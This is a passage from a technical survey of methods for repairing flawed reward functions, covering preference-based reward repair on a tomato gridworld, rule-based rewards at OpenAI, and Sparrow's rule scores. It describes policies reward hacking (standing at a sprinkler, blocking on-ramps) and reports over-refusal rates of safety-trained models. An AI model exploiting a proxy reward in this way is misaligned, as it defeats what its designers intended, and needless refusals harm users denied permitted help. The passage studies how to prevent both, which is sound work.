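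The application is a robot that moves among people. Suppose one policy reaches its goal in 10 seconds and passes pedestrians at half a metre, and another takes 12 seconds and passes at a full metre. Both are Pareto-optimal, and the choice between them depends on the place. A policy that takes 13 seconds and passes at 0.8 metres isn't Pareto-optimal, because the second policy is faster and keeps a greater distance. *Aligning Human Preferences* includes a user study that collected real preferences for this kind of navigation. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes how the method can move smoothly between the baseline objective and people's preferences by adjusting a model of social forces that steers the robot around pedestrians.

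Separate objectives are more flexible, but somebody has to choose the balance between them. A residual reward model learns one balance from the labels, which is simpler if all the labellers want roughly the same thing. If a hospital and a warehouse use the same robot, separate objectives are better, because the operator can change the balance without collecting new labels.

Two of the same researchers later led work that is closer to a correction. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, start with a reward network that has already learned a task and adapt it to a new style, such as closing a drawer slowly. They freeze the network's weights W and learn a small addition to each layer:

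W_new = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices with a rank of 16. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, they contain 8,192 numbers, an eighth of the 65,536 in W. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted reward is identical to the original. The correction acts inside the network instead of on its output, so a designer can't read it as a separate score. Removing BA still restores the original reward.

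The small correction preserved performance on the original task much better than retraining every weight. On a simulated button task with 200 scripted labels, the return on the original reward was 1,044 with the small correction and 210 with full retraining, and the small correction also scored better on the new style. Full retraining sometimes scored better on style alone. On a drawer task with 200 labels, its style score was −18, compared with −94 for the small correction, but its return on the original reward was 2,971, compared with 3,576.

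Marta and colleagues also tested the policies on two real robots, again with synthetic labels. A four-legged Spot robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. Over 20 episodes, it succeeded 65% of the time with the small correction, 75% with SURF and 10% with full retraining. However, SURF had near-collisions in 40% of episodes, compared with 10% for the small correction. On the drawer task, no method got a Franka arm to close the drawer completely, because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

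## Choosing comparisons when the policy exploits the proxy

In the tomato gridworld, a small task, a robot waters plants by walking over them, and a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. The task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which used a bucket instead of a sprinkler. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, the true reward gives credit only for the first visit to each of nine tomatoes. The proxy also gives credit for being at the sprinkler, so the best policy under the proxy walks there and stays for the rest of the 100 steps.

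The researchers tried the robot method of Cao and colleagues on this task. It still performed poorly after a large number of labels, for a reason that they could trace step by step:

1. The first policy, trained on the proxy alone, heads for the sprinkler. Three tomatoes lie on the way, and its trajectories differ mainly in how many of these they touch.
2. The labeller compares pairs of these trajectories and prefers the ones that water more tomatoes.
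3. The correction fits the labels by raising the reward of the three squares on the route.
4. The next policy has even more reason to take that route. It never visits the tomatoes in the top half of the grid, so no label ever concerns them, and the cycle repeats.

The labels also contain very little information about the sprinkler. Suppose one trajectory waters three tomatoes, another waters one, and both then spend 90 steps at the sprinkler, which gives p points per step. The difference in their returns is (3 + 90p) − (1 + 90p) = 2. The sprinkler's reward cancels, so the labels fit equally well whether p is 0 or 10.

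### Adding a reference policy to the comparison

Preference-based reward repair (PBRR) brings in different behaviour from a reference policy. This can be an older controller, a set of hand-written rules or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations, and it can be mediocre. The gridworld's reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but they aren't the three on the way to the sprinkler. Each round of PBRR has four steps:

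1. Train a policy on the corrected reward r₀ + g. In the first round, g is 0.
2. Run this policy k times and the reference policy k times.
3. Ask for a preference on every pair made of one trajectory from each policy, which gives k² labels.
4. Add these to all earlier labels, reset the correction's network and fit it again from the beginning.

When a trajectory that waters one tomato and spends 90 steps at the sprinkler is compared with a reference trajectory that waters three, the difference in returns is 3 − (1 + 90p) = 2 − 90p, so the sprinkler's reward no longer cancels. A preference for the reference trajectory contradicts any p above about 0.02.

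A reference policy can also constrain training. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out that designers choose proxies that work for the behaviour they expect. In ordinary human driving, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down when a policy optimises speed and reaches situations that human drivers never create. Laidlaw et al. therefore subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the policy's visits to states and actions diverge from those of a known base policy. In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language model training, the penalty prevented reward hacking while still allowing some improvement over the base policy.

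Penalizing distance from a base policy works without labels, but the base policy must be fairly good. In the gridworld, a strong penalty would keep the robot close to a policy that waters three of the nine tomatoes, and a weak one would let it return to the sprinkler. PBRR uses the reference policy only to produce comparisons, so the trained policy can move far from it.

### A loss that lowers the worse trajectory

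The standard preference loss doesn't determine whether the correction raises the better trajectory of a misranked pair or lowers the worse one. PBRR adds two penalties that do:

L = L_pref(r₀ + g) + λ₁ · mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean over D⁻ of g(τ_better)²

Here g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along trajectory τ. D⁺ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks in the same order as the labeller, and D⁻ contains the rest. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The λ₁ term keeps g near zero on both trajectories when the proxy ranks them correctly. The λ₂ term keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory of a misranked pair, so the loss favours fixing the ranking by lowering g on the other trajectory.

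For example, let A be a trajectory that waters one tomato and then collects 8 points at the sprinkler, and let B be a reference trajectory that waters three tomatoes. The proxy returns are 9 and 3, and the true returns are 1 and 3. With the proxy alone, the model assigns a probability of about 0.002 to B being preferred, which gives a loss of 6.0 when the label prefers B. To match the true returns, the correction has to raise B's return minus A's from −6 to +2, a shift of 8 points, which reduces the loss to 0.13. The table compares two ways of making that shift. It includes a trajectory C, which waters five other tomatoes and isn't in any labeled comparison.

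| Trajectory | Proxy return | True return | Shift shared equally | Only A lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stands at the sprinkler | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B: reference policy | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| C: waters five other tomatoes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both repairs fit the label equally well. If the correction splits the shift equally, B has the highest return and the next policy learns to copy the reference. If it only lowers A, C has the highest return and the next policy explores a part of the grid that nobody has labelled. The λ₂ penalty is 16λ₂ for the equal split and 0 for lowering A alone.

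Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw the first outcome when they ran PBRR with the standard loss. The correction gave high reward to the squares that the reference policy visits, and the trained policy went to those squares and ignored the tomatoes on the right side of the grid.

A label determines only the total reward to subtract from trajectory A. The network could subtract all 8 points from the steps at the sprinkler, or take some of them from the reward for the tomato that A watered on the way. It has to learn the right split from how trajectories differ across many pairs, and this is harder with whole episodes than with short clips.

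Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, because the implementation sets their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. With 50 pairs each weight is 0.2, and with 1,000 it is 0.01. Anyone rebuilding the method needs a rule for when D⁺ is empty, which can happen in the first round if the proxy misranks every pair. They should also check the scaling in the released code, because the formula already averages over pairs before this division.

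### Which reward errors do harm

The preference for lowering rewards has some theoretical support. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which errors in a proxy slow down or misdirect policy gradient training, the family of methods that PBRR's experiments and most language model training use. A policy of this kind keeps a score for each possible output and turns the scores into probabilities. In their simplest case, the score of output y changes at the rate

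π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward, and V the policy's average reward. The score therefore rises only if the reward is above average, and it rises slowly if the output is rare.

In one experiment by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79 respectively, the average reward is −0.62. The best output's score then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, and the mediocre one's grows about 18 times faster, at 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.284. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. They prove that this delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks. If a faulty proxy gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output's score rises, so the proxy's error speeds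 up learning.

They divide errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones:

| Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output has the highest reward | Harmful: reward hacking |
| A bad output has a middling reward, and the policy produces it more often than the best output | Harmful: training stalls around it |
| An output other than the best one has the wrong reward, but still one below the starting average | Usually benign |
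| An output that the policy almost never produces has the wrong reward | Benign for a limited time |
| A mediocre, common output has too low a reward | Can be beneficial |

The equal split in the tomato example creates the kind of error that causes stalling, because it raises the reward of mediocre behaviour that the policy can easily find. Lowering only the exploit's reward avoids this, since it doesn't raise the reward of any other behaviour. This also suggests labelling behaviour that the current policy produces often and that the proxy scores above average. Sampling trajectories from the current policy, as PBRR does, finds such behaviour automatically.

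Shang and colleagues point out that if the proxy gives the best output too low a reward, the policy may never learn it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that proxies which are too generous account for exactly the harmful errors that Shang and colleagues identify. The fourth row of the table also offers less protection than it seems to. In the proof, the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so a robot that rarely visits the sprinkler at first can still learn to stay there. Even for one unit of time, with features of length 1 and the largest possible error, keeping the policy within 0.01 of the correct one requires a starting probability below about 5 in 10 million.

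The theory covers a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact gradients. To test it on real language models, Shang and colleagues trained four with 13 reward models and checked whether a modified accuracy score could predict which reward model would give the best results. The score ignores a misranked pair if the worse answer's reward is below the policy's average. It was usually a better predictor than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories are a reasonable guide to which mistakes to look for, but a designer can't yet use them to choose between two corrected rewards.

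### Results on four benchmarks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the gridworld and three detailed simulators from earlier research on reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the proxy teaches | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitates real government policies | 6,241 |
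| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic Control | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato gridworld | Gives credit at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

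The researchers compared PBRR with five other methods. One trains on the uncorrected proxy with a penalty like that of Laidlaw and colleagues. Two learn a reward from scratch, and two learn a correction with the ordinary preference loss. One method in each pair also has the penalty. The researchers chose the type and strength of penalty by checking the true reward, which gave the penalized methods help that PBRR didn't have. The method that learns from scratch without a penalty could also compare trajectories from the reference policy.

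After two rounds of labels, PBRR was well ahead of every baseline on three tasks. In Traffic Control it only matched learning from scratch. It ended up better than the reference policy on all four tasks, and no baseline had a better final result within the label budgets.

The main results used 3 random seeds. The researchers later ran 6 more for PBRR and the four baselines that use preferences, mostly for fewer rounds. With all 9 seeds, PBRR beat each of these baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on every task except Traffic Control. One significant round is a lenient standard when there are several rounds and four baselines. The stronger evidence is that PBRR's interquartile mean was at least as high as every baseline's on every task in every round from the second on.

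PBRR was also steadier than the other methods on every task except insulin dosing. When the reward was learned from scratch, performance rose and fell as labels accumulated. In the gridworld, the true reward counts only first visits to tomato squares. After 1,800 labels, the learned reward instead counted any time spent on one, because trajectories with more such visits had always been preferred. The labelled trajectories didn't distinguish between the two rules, and the resulting policy stayed on a single tomato. Such instability makes a method hard to use in practice, since a designer without access to the true reward can't tell which round produced the good policy.

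A program, rather than people, generated every label in these experiments by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model, using the true discounted returns of the two trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that collecting so many labels from experts would cost too much. Two rounds of the pandemic task use 12,482 labels, more than twice the 5,000 that Cao and colleagues use in a standard robot run. "Fewer preferences" here means fewer than the baselines need, but still far more than most projects could collect from people.

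A person might need to make fewer judgements than there are labels, because the same trajectories appear in many comparisons. The 361 gridworld labels compare each of 19 trajectories from one policy with each of 19 from the other. A person who could score all 38 trajectories would supply much of the same information in about a tenth of the judgements. The saving would be larger in the pandemic task, which has 158 trajectories per round.

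The insulin labels are the least realistic. Memory limits forced the researchers to cut each 5,760-step episode into thirds, which start and end in different states, so total reward and regret can rank them differently. They also used a discount factor of 0.99. If the discount restarts in each third, 99% of the weight falls on the first 460 of its 1,920 steps, and the simulated labeller, unlike a doctor, almost ignores the patient's health after that.

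### Ablations and changed conditions

PBRR differs from the baselines in its loss and in its choice of comparisons. To separate their effects, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first replaced PBRR's loss with the standard one, which made results less stable and worse on all four tasks. They then trained the two baselines that also learn a correction with PBRR's loss, and these still needed more labels than PBRR on every task except Traffic Control. The choice of comparisons evidently matters less in that task, which may be why PBRR has no clear lead there. Removing only one of the loss's two penalties hurt performance on just two tasks. The λ₁ penalty mattered more for pandemic policy, and the λ₂ penalty mattered more for insulin dosing.

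Adding comparisons between two trajectories from the current policy mostly did not help. When these made up half the labels, early results were worse in the gridworld and the pandemic task, and later results declined in insulin dosing. In the pandemic task, however, they eventually led to a better policy than PBRR's usual comparisons did. Once the policy is clearly better than the reference, comparing the two probably provides less information, so it would be worth testing a schedule that starts with those comparisons and gradually adds comparisons between two of the policy's own trajectories.

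The loss is designed for proxies that are too generous, so the researchers also tested proxies meant to be too harsh, and PBRR still outperformed the other repair methods. The evidence is good for the gridworld test, where the proxy penalised three tomatoes, and for the traffic test, where it lacked a speed term. The pandemic test is less convincing because its proxy was the true reward with the penalty for critical cases cut to a twentieth. Shrinking a penalty can only raise the reward, so this proxy still fits the paper's definition of optimistic, which is that it never gives less than the true reward. The original insulin proxy is a better example of harshness, since it penalises good treatment for being expensive, and PBRR repaired it.

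Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one left performance largely unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy needs to cover different states from the trained policy but doesn't need to perform well. This is encouraging for designers who have no controller to start from, but the result probably depends on the exploit being worse than random behaviour, as blocking an on-ramp may well be. If the exploit is mediocre at the task and random behaviour is terrible, the labeller will prefer the exploit. The labels will then agree with the proxy, and the λ₁ penalty will discourage correcting the proxy's mistake.

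Random labelling errors cause a similar problem. A label that wrongly favours the sprinkler over the reference agrees with the proxy, so the pair goes into D⁺ and pulls the correction towards zero on both trajectories. The researchers tested noisier labels only in the gridworld, by dividing every difference in return by a temperature before sampling the label. A temperature of 1.1 made no difference, but a temperature of 2 made performance worse. A pair that the simulated labeller would judge correctly 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 is judged correctly only 75% of the time at a temperature of 2. No test used a labeller with a consistent bias, such as one who also thinks the tomatoes under the sprinkler look watered.

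### Where the repair can stop

PBRR can stop too early if the proxy ranks the best action low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show this with a task in which the agent chooses once among four end states. The rewards below are illustrative and follow the same pattern.

| End state | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 (reference policy) | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |

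The first policy goes to state 1. The labeller compares it with state 3 and prefers state 3, so the correction lowers state 1's estimated reward below 5. The next policy goes to state 4, which the labeller also compares with state 3. The labeller prefers state 4, as the proxy predicts, so the comparison shows no error to correct. The policy stays at state 4, which has a true reward of 6, and never tries state 2, which has a true reward of 10.

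This can happen even with a generous proxy. Suppose the proxy gives state 2 its correct value of 10 but gives state 4 a reward of 12. With error-free labels, the policy again stops at state 4. Noisy labels can help here because the share of people who prefer state 4 shows how much better it is. A true difference of 2 points implies 88% agreement, whereas the proxy's difference of 7 implies 99.9%. With enough labels and a weak enough penalty, the correction would lower state 4 to about 7, and the policy would move on to state 2.

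If the trained policy gets stuck, the version of PBRR with a regret bound can escape by comparing the two policies whose relative performance is most uncertain, but finding those policies is impractical when the reward is a neural network. A more practical safeguard is to label some trajectories from a third source, such as a second controller or a policy trained to explore, whenever the trained policy stops changing.

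Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the version in the main experiments. If the policy is the same in two consecutive rounds, its expected true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof compares trajectories by regret, measured against the best possible decisions. The policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so its trajectories have zero regret under that reward, and no reference trajectory can have less. The labels rank trajectories by true regret, and the corrected reward agrees with every label, so no reference trajectory can have less true regret than any of the policy's trajectories either.

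The guarantee rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, which is optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. But it needs strong assumptions:

- The labels contain no errors and reflect regret, and the correction's loss uses a regret model too.
- They cover every pair of trajectories that the two policies can produce.
- The corrected reward fits all of them, and both penalties fade to zero.
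- Training finds the exact best policy for the corrected reward.

The experiments used noisy labels based on total reward, 19 to 79 trajectories from each policy, and approximate training. The theorem doesn't show that the policy eventually stops changing. With a random reference policy, it guarantees only that the policy is no worse than random. A designer who needs a meaningful safety guarantee should use the best reference policy available, even though PBRR's average performance hardly depended on which one was used.

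### Why the robot experiments succeeded without a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that Cao and colleagues' method works on robots because the proxy already leads the policy towards the goal. A robot that earns reward for moving its hand to a button will sometimes press it. The clips then include both successes and failures, so the correction can learn from the labels what the proxy leaves out. Policies trained on a proxy alone partly succeed, which fits this explanation.

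Some robot proxies, such as the reward for an upright torso, don't reward progress towards the goal at all. But walking upright doesn't reduce that reward, so a small reward for movement from the correction is enough to change the best policy. In the gridworld, the robot loses proxy reward for every step it spends away from the sprinkler to reach a distant tomato. The correction has to outweigh this loss before the robot will leave, and no comparison trains it to do so. Proxies that merely omit something are therefore much easier to repair from the policy's own behaviour than proxies that reward an alternative to the task.

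The success with negated proxies is hard to explain this way, though the source of the clips may account for part of it. Cao and colleagues draw clips from a replay buffer, which also holds the varied behaviour of earlier policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rebuilt the method with a different training algorithm, PPO, and describe drawing comparisons from the current policy. Their correction also doesn't take the proxy's value as an input, and in the original that input helps to undo a wrong sign. The gridworld result is therefore strong evidence about the effect of where comparisons come from, but weaker evidence about how the original program would have performed.

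Before collecting many labels, a designer can find out which situation applies by training a policy on the proxy alone and watching about 20 episodes. If the policy gets further with the real task in some episodes than in others, comparing its episodes with each other should be informative. If nearly all of them end in the same exploit, the designer needs to compare them with episodes from a reference policy.

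### Corrective actions as labels

A person who sees the robot standing at the sprinkler could also point out a better action. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines such labels with a proxy reward. The labeller watches a clip of 10 or 25 steps, picks one step and names a better action, or leaves the clip uncorrected if every action was good. Unlike a preference, this label identifies the step that went wrong. It can also introduce behaviour that no existing policy shows, whereas PBRR relies on the reference policy to introduce new behaviour.

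Their method changes the agent's action values and leaves the reward as it is. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, and let a_L be the labeller's action. The loss for one label is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_L)

where m(a) is 0 for the labeller's action and 0.05 for every other. It reaches zero when the labeller's action beats all the others by at least 0.05. Each round collects labels, trains on them until the agent agrees with 98%, and then trains on the proxy reward and the labels together. In this last phase, the agent's own earlier choices serve as extra labels in states that nobody has corrected.

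On Atari games, the proxy kept only the sign of each change in score. An earlier agent acted as the labeller and corrected less than 1% of the steps. The table gives game scores for the larger label budgets. The "labels only" column shows the better of two imitation methods.

| Game | Labels | Labeller | Proxy only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2,000 | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
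| Seaquest | 8,000 | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Alien | 8,000 | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 16,000 | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |

Using both sources was usually much better than using either one alone, and in Seaquest the agent outperformed its labeller. The method still worked when up to a quarter of the corrective actions were random. However, the simulated labeller had an advantage over people because it always corrected the step with the largest loss in value.

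A small study with human participants used 500 labels per task. In a driving task where the proxy only penalised crashes, the car learned to overtake at high speed, which it never did when trained on the proxy alone. This car crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the labels.

None of these proxies has a strong exploit like the sprinkler, and corrective actions would probably work poorly against one. If the labeller tells the robot to leave the sprinkler, the proxy still makes going back the best move on the next square, so the labeller has to correct that step too, and then the steps around it. A correction to the reward could remove the sprinkler's credit once, and retraining would change the best action everywhere. The same correction could also be used to train another policy.

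*MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) learns a correction to the reward from a person who watches a robot and takes over whenever it does something undesirable. The method assumes that the robot's existing policy is optimal, apart from some randomness, for an unknown reward r, and that the person's reward is r plus a weighted sum of chosen features. It adjusts the weights by comparing the features recorded while the person is in control with those that the current policy produces in simulation. For example, if the person keeps 20 metres behind the next car and the policy keeps 12, the weight on distance rises until the two distances match.

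The method never needs to know r. The existing policy already contains the necessary information, because the logarithm of an action's probability shows how good that action is under r compared with the alternatives. The new policy chooses actions with probability proportional to

exp((Q_R(s, a) + α log π(a | s)) / α̂)

where Q_R is the additional value that comes from the correction, and α and α̂ set how random the old and new policies are. Training continues until the person intervenes in less than a chosen share of the time steps. Chen and colleagues report that this took fewer interventions than the baselines in simulated and real tasks.

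In the gridworld, this method could learn a negative weight for standing at the sprinkler from a few interventions, but only if it had a feature for standing there. It also needs a simulator and a person who can perform the task. That is realistic for driving or moving a robot arm, but few people could take over an insulin pump minute by minute and do better. For such tasks, it is easier for people to compare outcomes.

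## Adding rule-based terms to a language model's reward

In most of the robot experiments, the proxy was a reward written in code, and the correction was learned from preference labels. Developers of language models often reverse these roles. Their proxy is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score answers. Its scores mostly reflect helpfulness, so it can rank a dangerous answer above a refusal. The developers correct it with explicit rules, such as "a refusal should not criticise the user". People label only enough answers to check that a program applies the rules properly.

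In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a version they developed at OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used this version in safety training since the launch of GPT-4.

### From a written policy to a reward

1. Researchers write a behaviour policy that assigns a type of response to each kind of request. In the published example, a request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A message about wanting to self-harm gets a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's distress. Harmless requests get a full answer, even if they mention a dangerous subject.
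2. They break the policy into 21 propositions, each of which is true or false of an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user's request". An apology is required in a hard refusal, while judgemental language makes any refusal unacceptable.
3. A language model, the grader, reads the request, the answer and one proposition, and replies yes or no. Its probability of replying yes becomes a feature of the answer. Five more features combine these probabilities to estimate whether the answer is ideal, acceptable, unacceptable, illogical or forbidden.
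4. Another model writes four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer with forbidden content. The policy determines their ranking, so nobody has to compare them.
5. A program fits one weight per feature, so that the reward model's score plus the rule term ranks the answers correctly.
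6. Reinforcement learning trains the language model on that sum.

For a request p and an answer c, the total reward is

R_total(p, c) = R_RM(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where R_RM is the reward model's score, φᵢ are the features and wᵢ their weights. The fit minimises a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which one answer should rank above the other:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point.

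This correction is a favourable case for learning from few examples because it has only 18 to 23 features, depending on the response type, and the people who wrote the policy chose them because they matter. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per response type were enough to fit the weights well, and the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. Human labels are used only in step 3, where the researchers marked the propositions as true or false for 518 answers and used these labels to improve the grader's instructions. The method saves human time but uses a lot of computation, because a grader about the size of GPT-4 has to judge 13 to 18 propositions for every safety-related answer during training.

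### How large a rule's weight should be

Suppose that a user asks for help with a crime. The reward model gives a judgemental refusal 2.0 and a polite one 1.2. The grader's probability that the refusal is judgemental is 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With a penalty of w on this feature, the total rewards are

judgemental: 2.0 − 0.95w
polite: 1.2 − 0.05w

The polite refusal scores higher once w exceeds about 0.89, the point where 0.9w equals 0.8. The hinge loss continues to raise w until the polite refusal leads by a full point, at w = 2.0, where the loss reaches zero. The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, and because these synthetic rankings contain no contradictions, it would keep increasing the weight throughout training. Mu and colleagues also penalise large weights, using the strongest penalty that doesn't increase the number of ranking errors. OpenAI explains that the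 rules should change the score no more than necessary, so that the reward model can still influence qualities such as writing style.

A weight that is too large does harm because the grader makes mistakes. For example, suppose a penalty v on forbidden content applies to every request. One user asks for instructions for a crime, and another asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. Because of the word "kill", the grader assigns a 20% probability that the correct answer to the second request contains forbidden content.

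| Answer | Reward model | Grader's probability | Total, v = 2 | Total, v = 5 | Total, v = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime: gives instructions | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| Crime: refuses | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Python: answers | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Python: refuses | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At v = 2 the model learns to help with the crime, and at v = 12 it learns to refuse the programming question. Any weight between 3.1 and 10 gives the right behaviour on both. Adding a penalty of 1 for refusing a harmless request would raise the upper limit from 10 to 15, but the program would then have to classify requests as harmless or not.

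A program marked 2,537 training prompts for hard refusal, and people disagreed with about 10% of those labels. If some of those 250 or so prompts were harmless, the rule term rewarded the model for refusing them, and a larger weight on that term would have made this worse.

Mu and colleagues compared fitted weights with weights set by hand. The hand-set weights decreased in steps from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a forbidden one, and a second version multiplied them by 10. The table gives percentages for a medium-sized model. The paper's appendix appears to swap two column headings in several rows, so the table here follows its text in matching values to headings.

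| Rule weights | Avoids unsafe content | Answers harmless requests | Ideal style in hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Hand-set, −1 to 1 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Hand-set, −10 to 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Fitted | about 94 | about 94 | 76.7 |

Multiplying the hand-set weights by 10 made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, as in the example. The original weights hardly improved refusal style, probably because an ideal refusal gained only two thirds of a point over one with minor faults, a difference that the reward model's scores could easily outweigh. Fitting the weights gave the best refusal style and the fewest needless refusals of the three, with some loss of safety.

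### What the safety experiment found

The main experiment compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second also used human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the helpfulness reward model plus the rules. Team researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them, on 283 harmless requests and 70 that called for a hard refusal. The last two columns use public prompts and automatic grading.

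| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Answers harmless requests | F1 | Safe on WildChat | Answers on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The rules give the highest F1, and all three models scored about the same on general capability tests.

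However, the model trained on human data was safer than the one trained with rules. F1 counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, but few designers would weigh them equally. Per 100 dangerous and 100 harmless requests, the model trained with rules gives 2.7 more unsafe answers and 12.3 fewer needless refusals than the one trained on human data. The human data are therefore the better choice if one unsafe answer is worse than about 4.5 needless refusals. On the public prompts, which are harder to answer safely, the two models break even when an unsafe answer is only about as bad as one needless refusal.

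The first version of the human-data baseline refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its data included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding refusals from a list of about 50. Some of the baseline's remaining caution may come from the mix of examples, in which case better-chosen human labels would narrow the gap.

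When the researchers cut the human data to 518 answers, the same number labelled for the rules, the medium-sized model's F1 was 81.5, compared with 94.1 with the rules. The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the people who wrote them put expert knowledge into the propositions as well as the labels.

Adding rules also corrected reward models that were too cautious. It reduced needless refusals by about 16 percentage points with the reward model trained on human safety data, and by about 10 with one trained under an outdated policy. This is probably the most useful result for developers, since they can keep the old labels and change only the rules.

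Using the rules alone on safety prompts, without the reward model's score, reduced F1 only from 94.1 to 92.7. Evidently, the rules largely determine whether the model refuses. The reward model should have more effect on the quality of the answers, which these scores barely measure.

### Sparrow's learned rule scores

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues had already added rule scores to a reward model in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), but their scores were learned from human labels. They trained Sparrow, a dialogue agent at DeepMind, with 23 short rules such as "do not offer financial advice". Each participant received one rule, tried to make the agent break it, and then marked whether it had. A 70-billion-parameter language model learned from these labels to predict whether a dialogue breaks a given rule. Mu and colleagues estimate that this took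 more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was the sum of a preference score and the average of the rule scores, along with simple checks that the answer was valid and concise. Glaese and colleagues did not fit weights for the two scores, but subtracted a running mean from each and divided by a running standard deviation. This puts the scores on the same scale, but it doesn't ensure that their sum ranks answers correctly.

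With this normalisation, the penalty for breaking a rule can also change during training. One certain violation lowers the average of 23 rule scores by 1/23, or about 0.043. If the standard deviation of that average is 0.02, the violation lowers the normalised score by 2.2 points. If the agent becomes more consistent and the standard deviation halves, the same violation lowers it by 4.3 points. This unintentionally shifts the balance between rules and preferences.

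People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training on preferences alone made the agent more popular but also more likely to break rules, while the combined reward reduced violations and kept most of the gain in popularity. The agent did not improve on five rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on these rules, and web searches often turned up convincing support for answers that broke them. Many of the people who compared answers had also never worked with the rules, so they may have preferred answers that broke them, which would have led the preference score to reward answers that the rule score penalised.

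### Format checks, extracted rules and verifiers

Some later systems add very simple terms. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for a reasoning model on general questions is a reward model's score plus a format term. On all questions, the reward also includes the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language. This language term made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The developers used the preference-based reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Limiting how long a policy trains against a proxy is a simple precaution that works even for faults that no rule describes.

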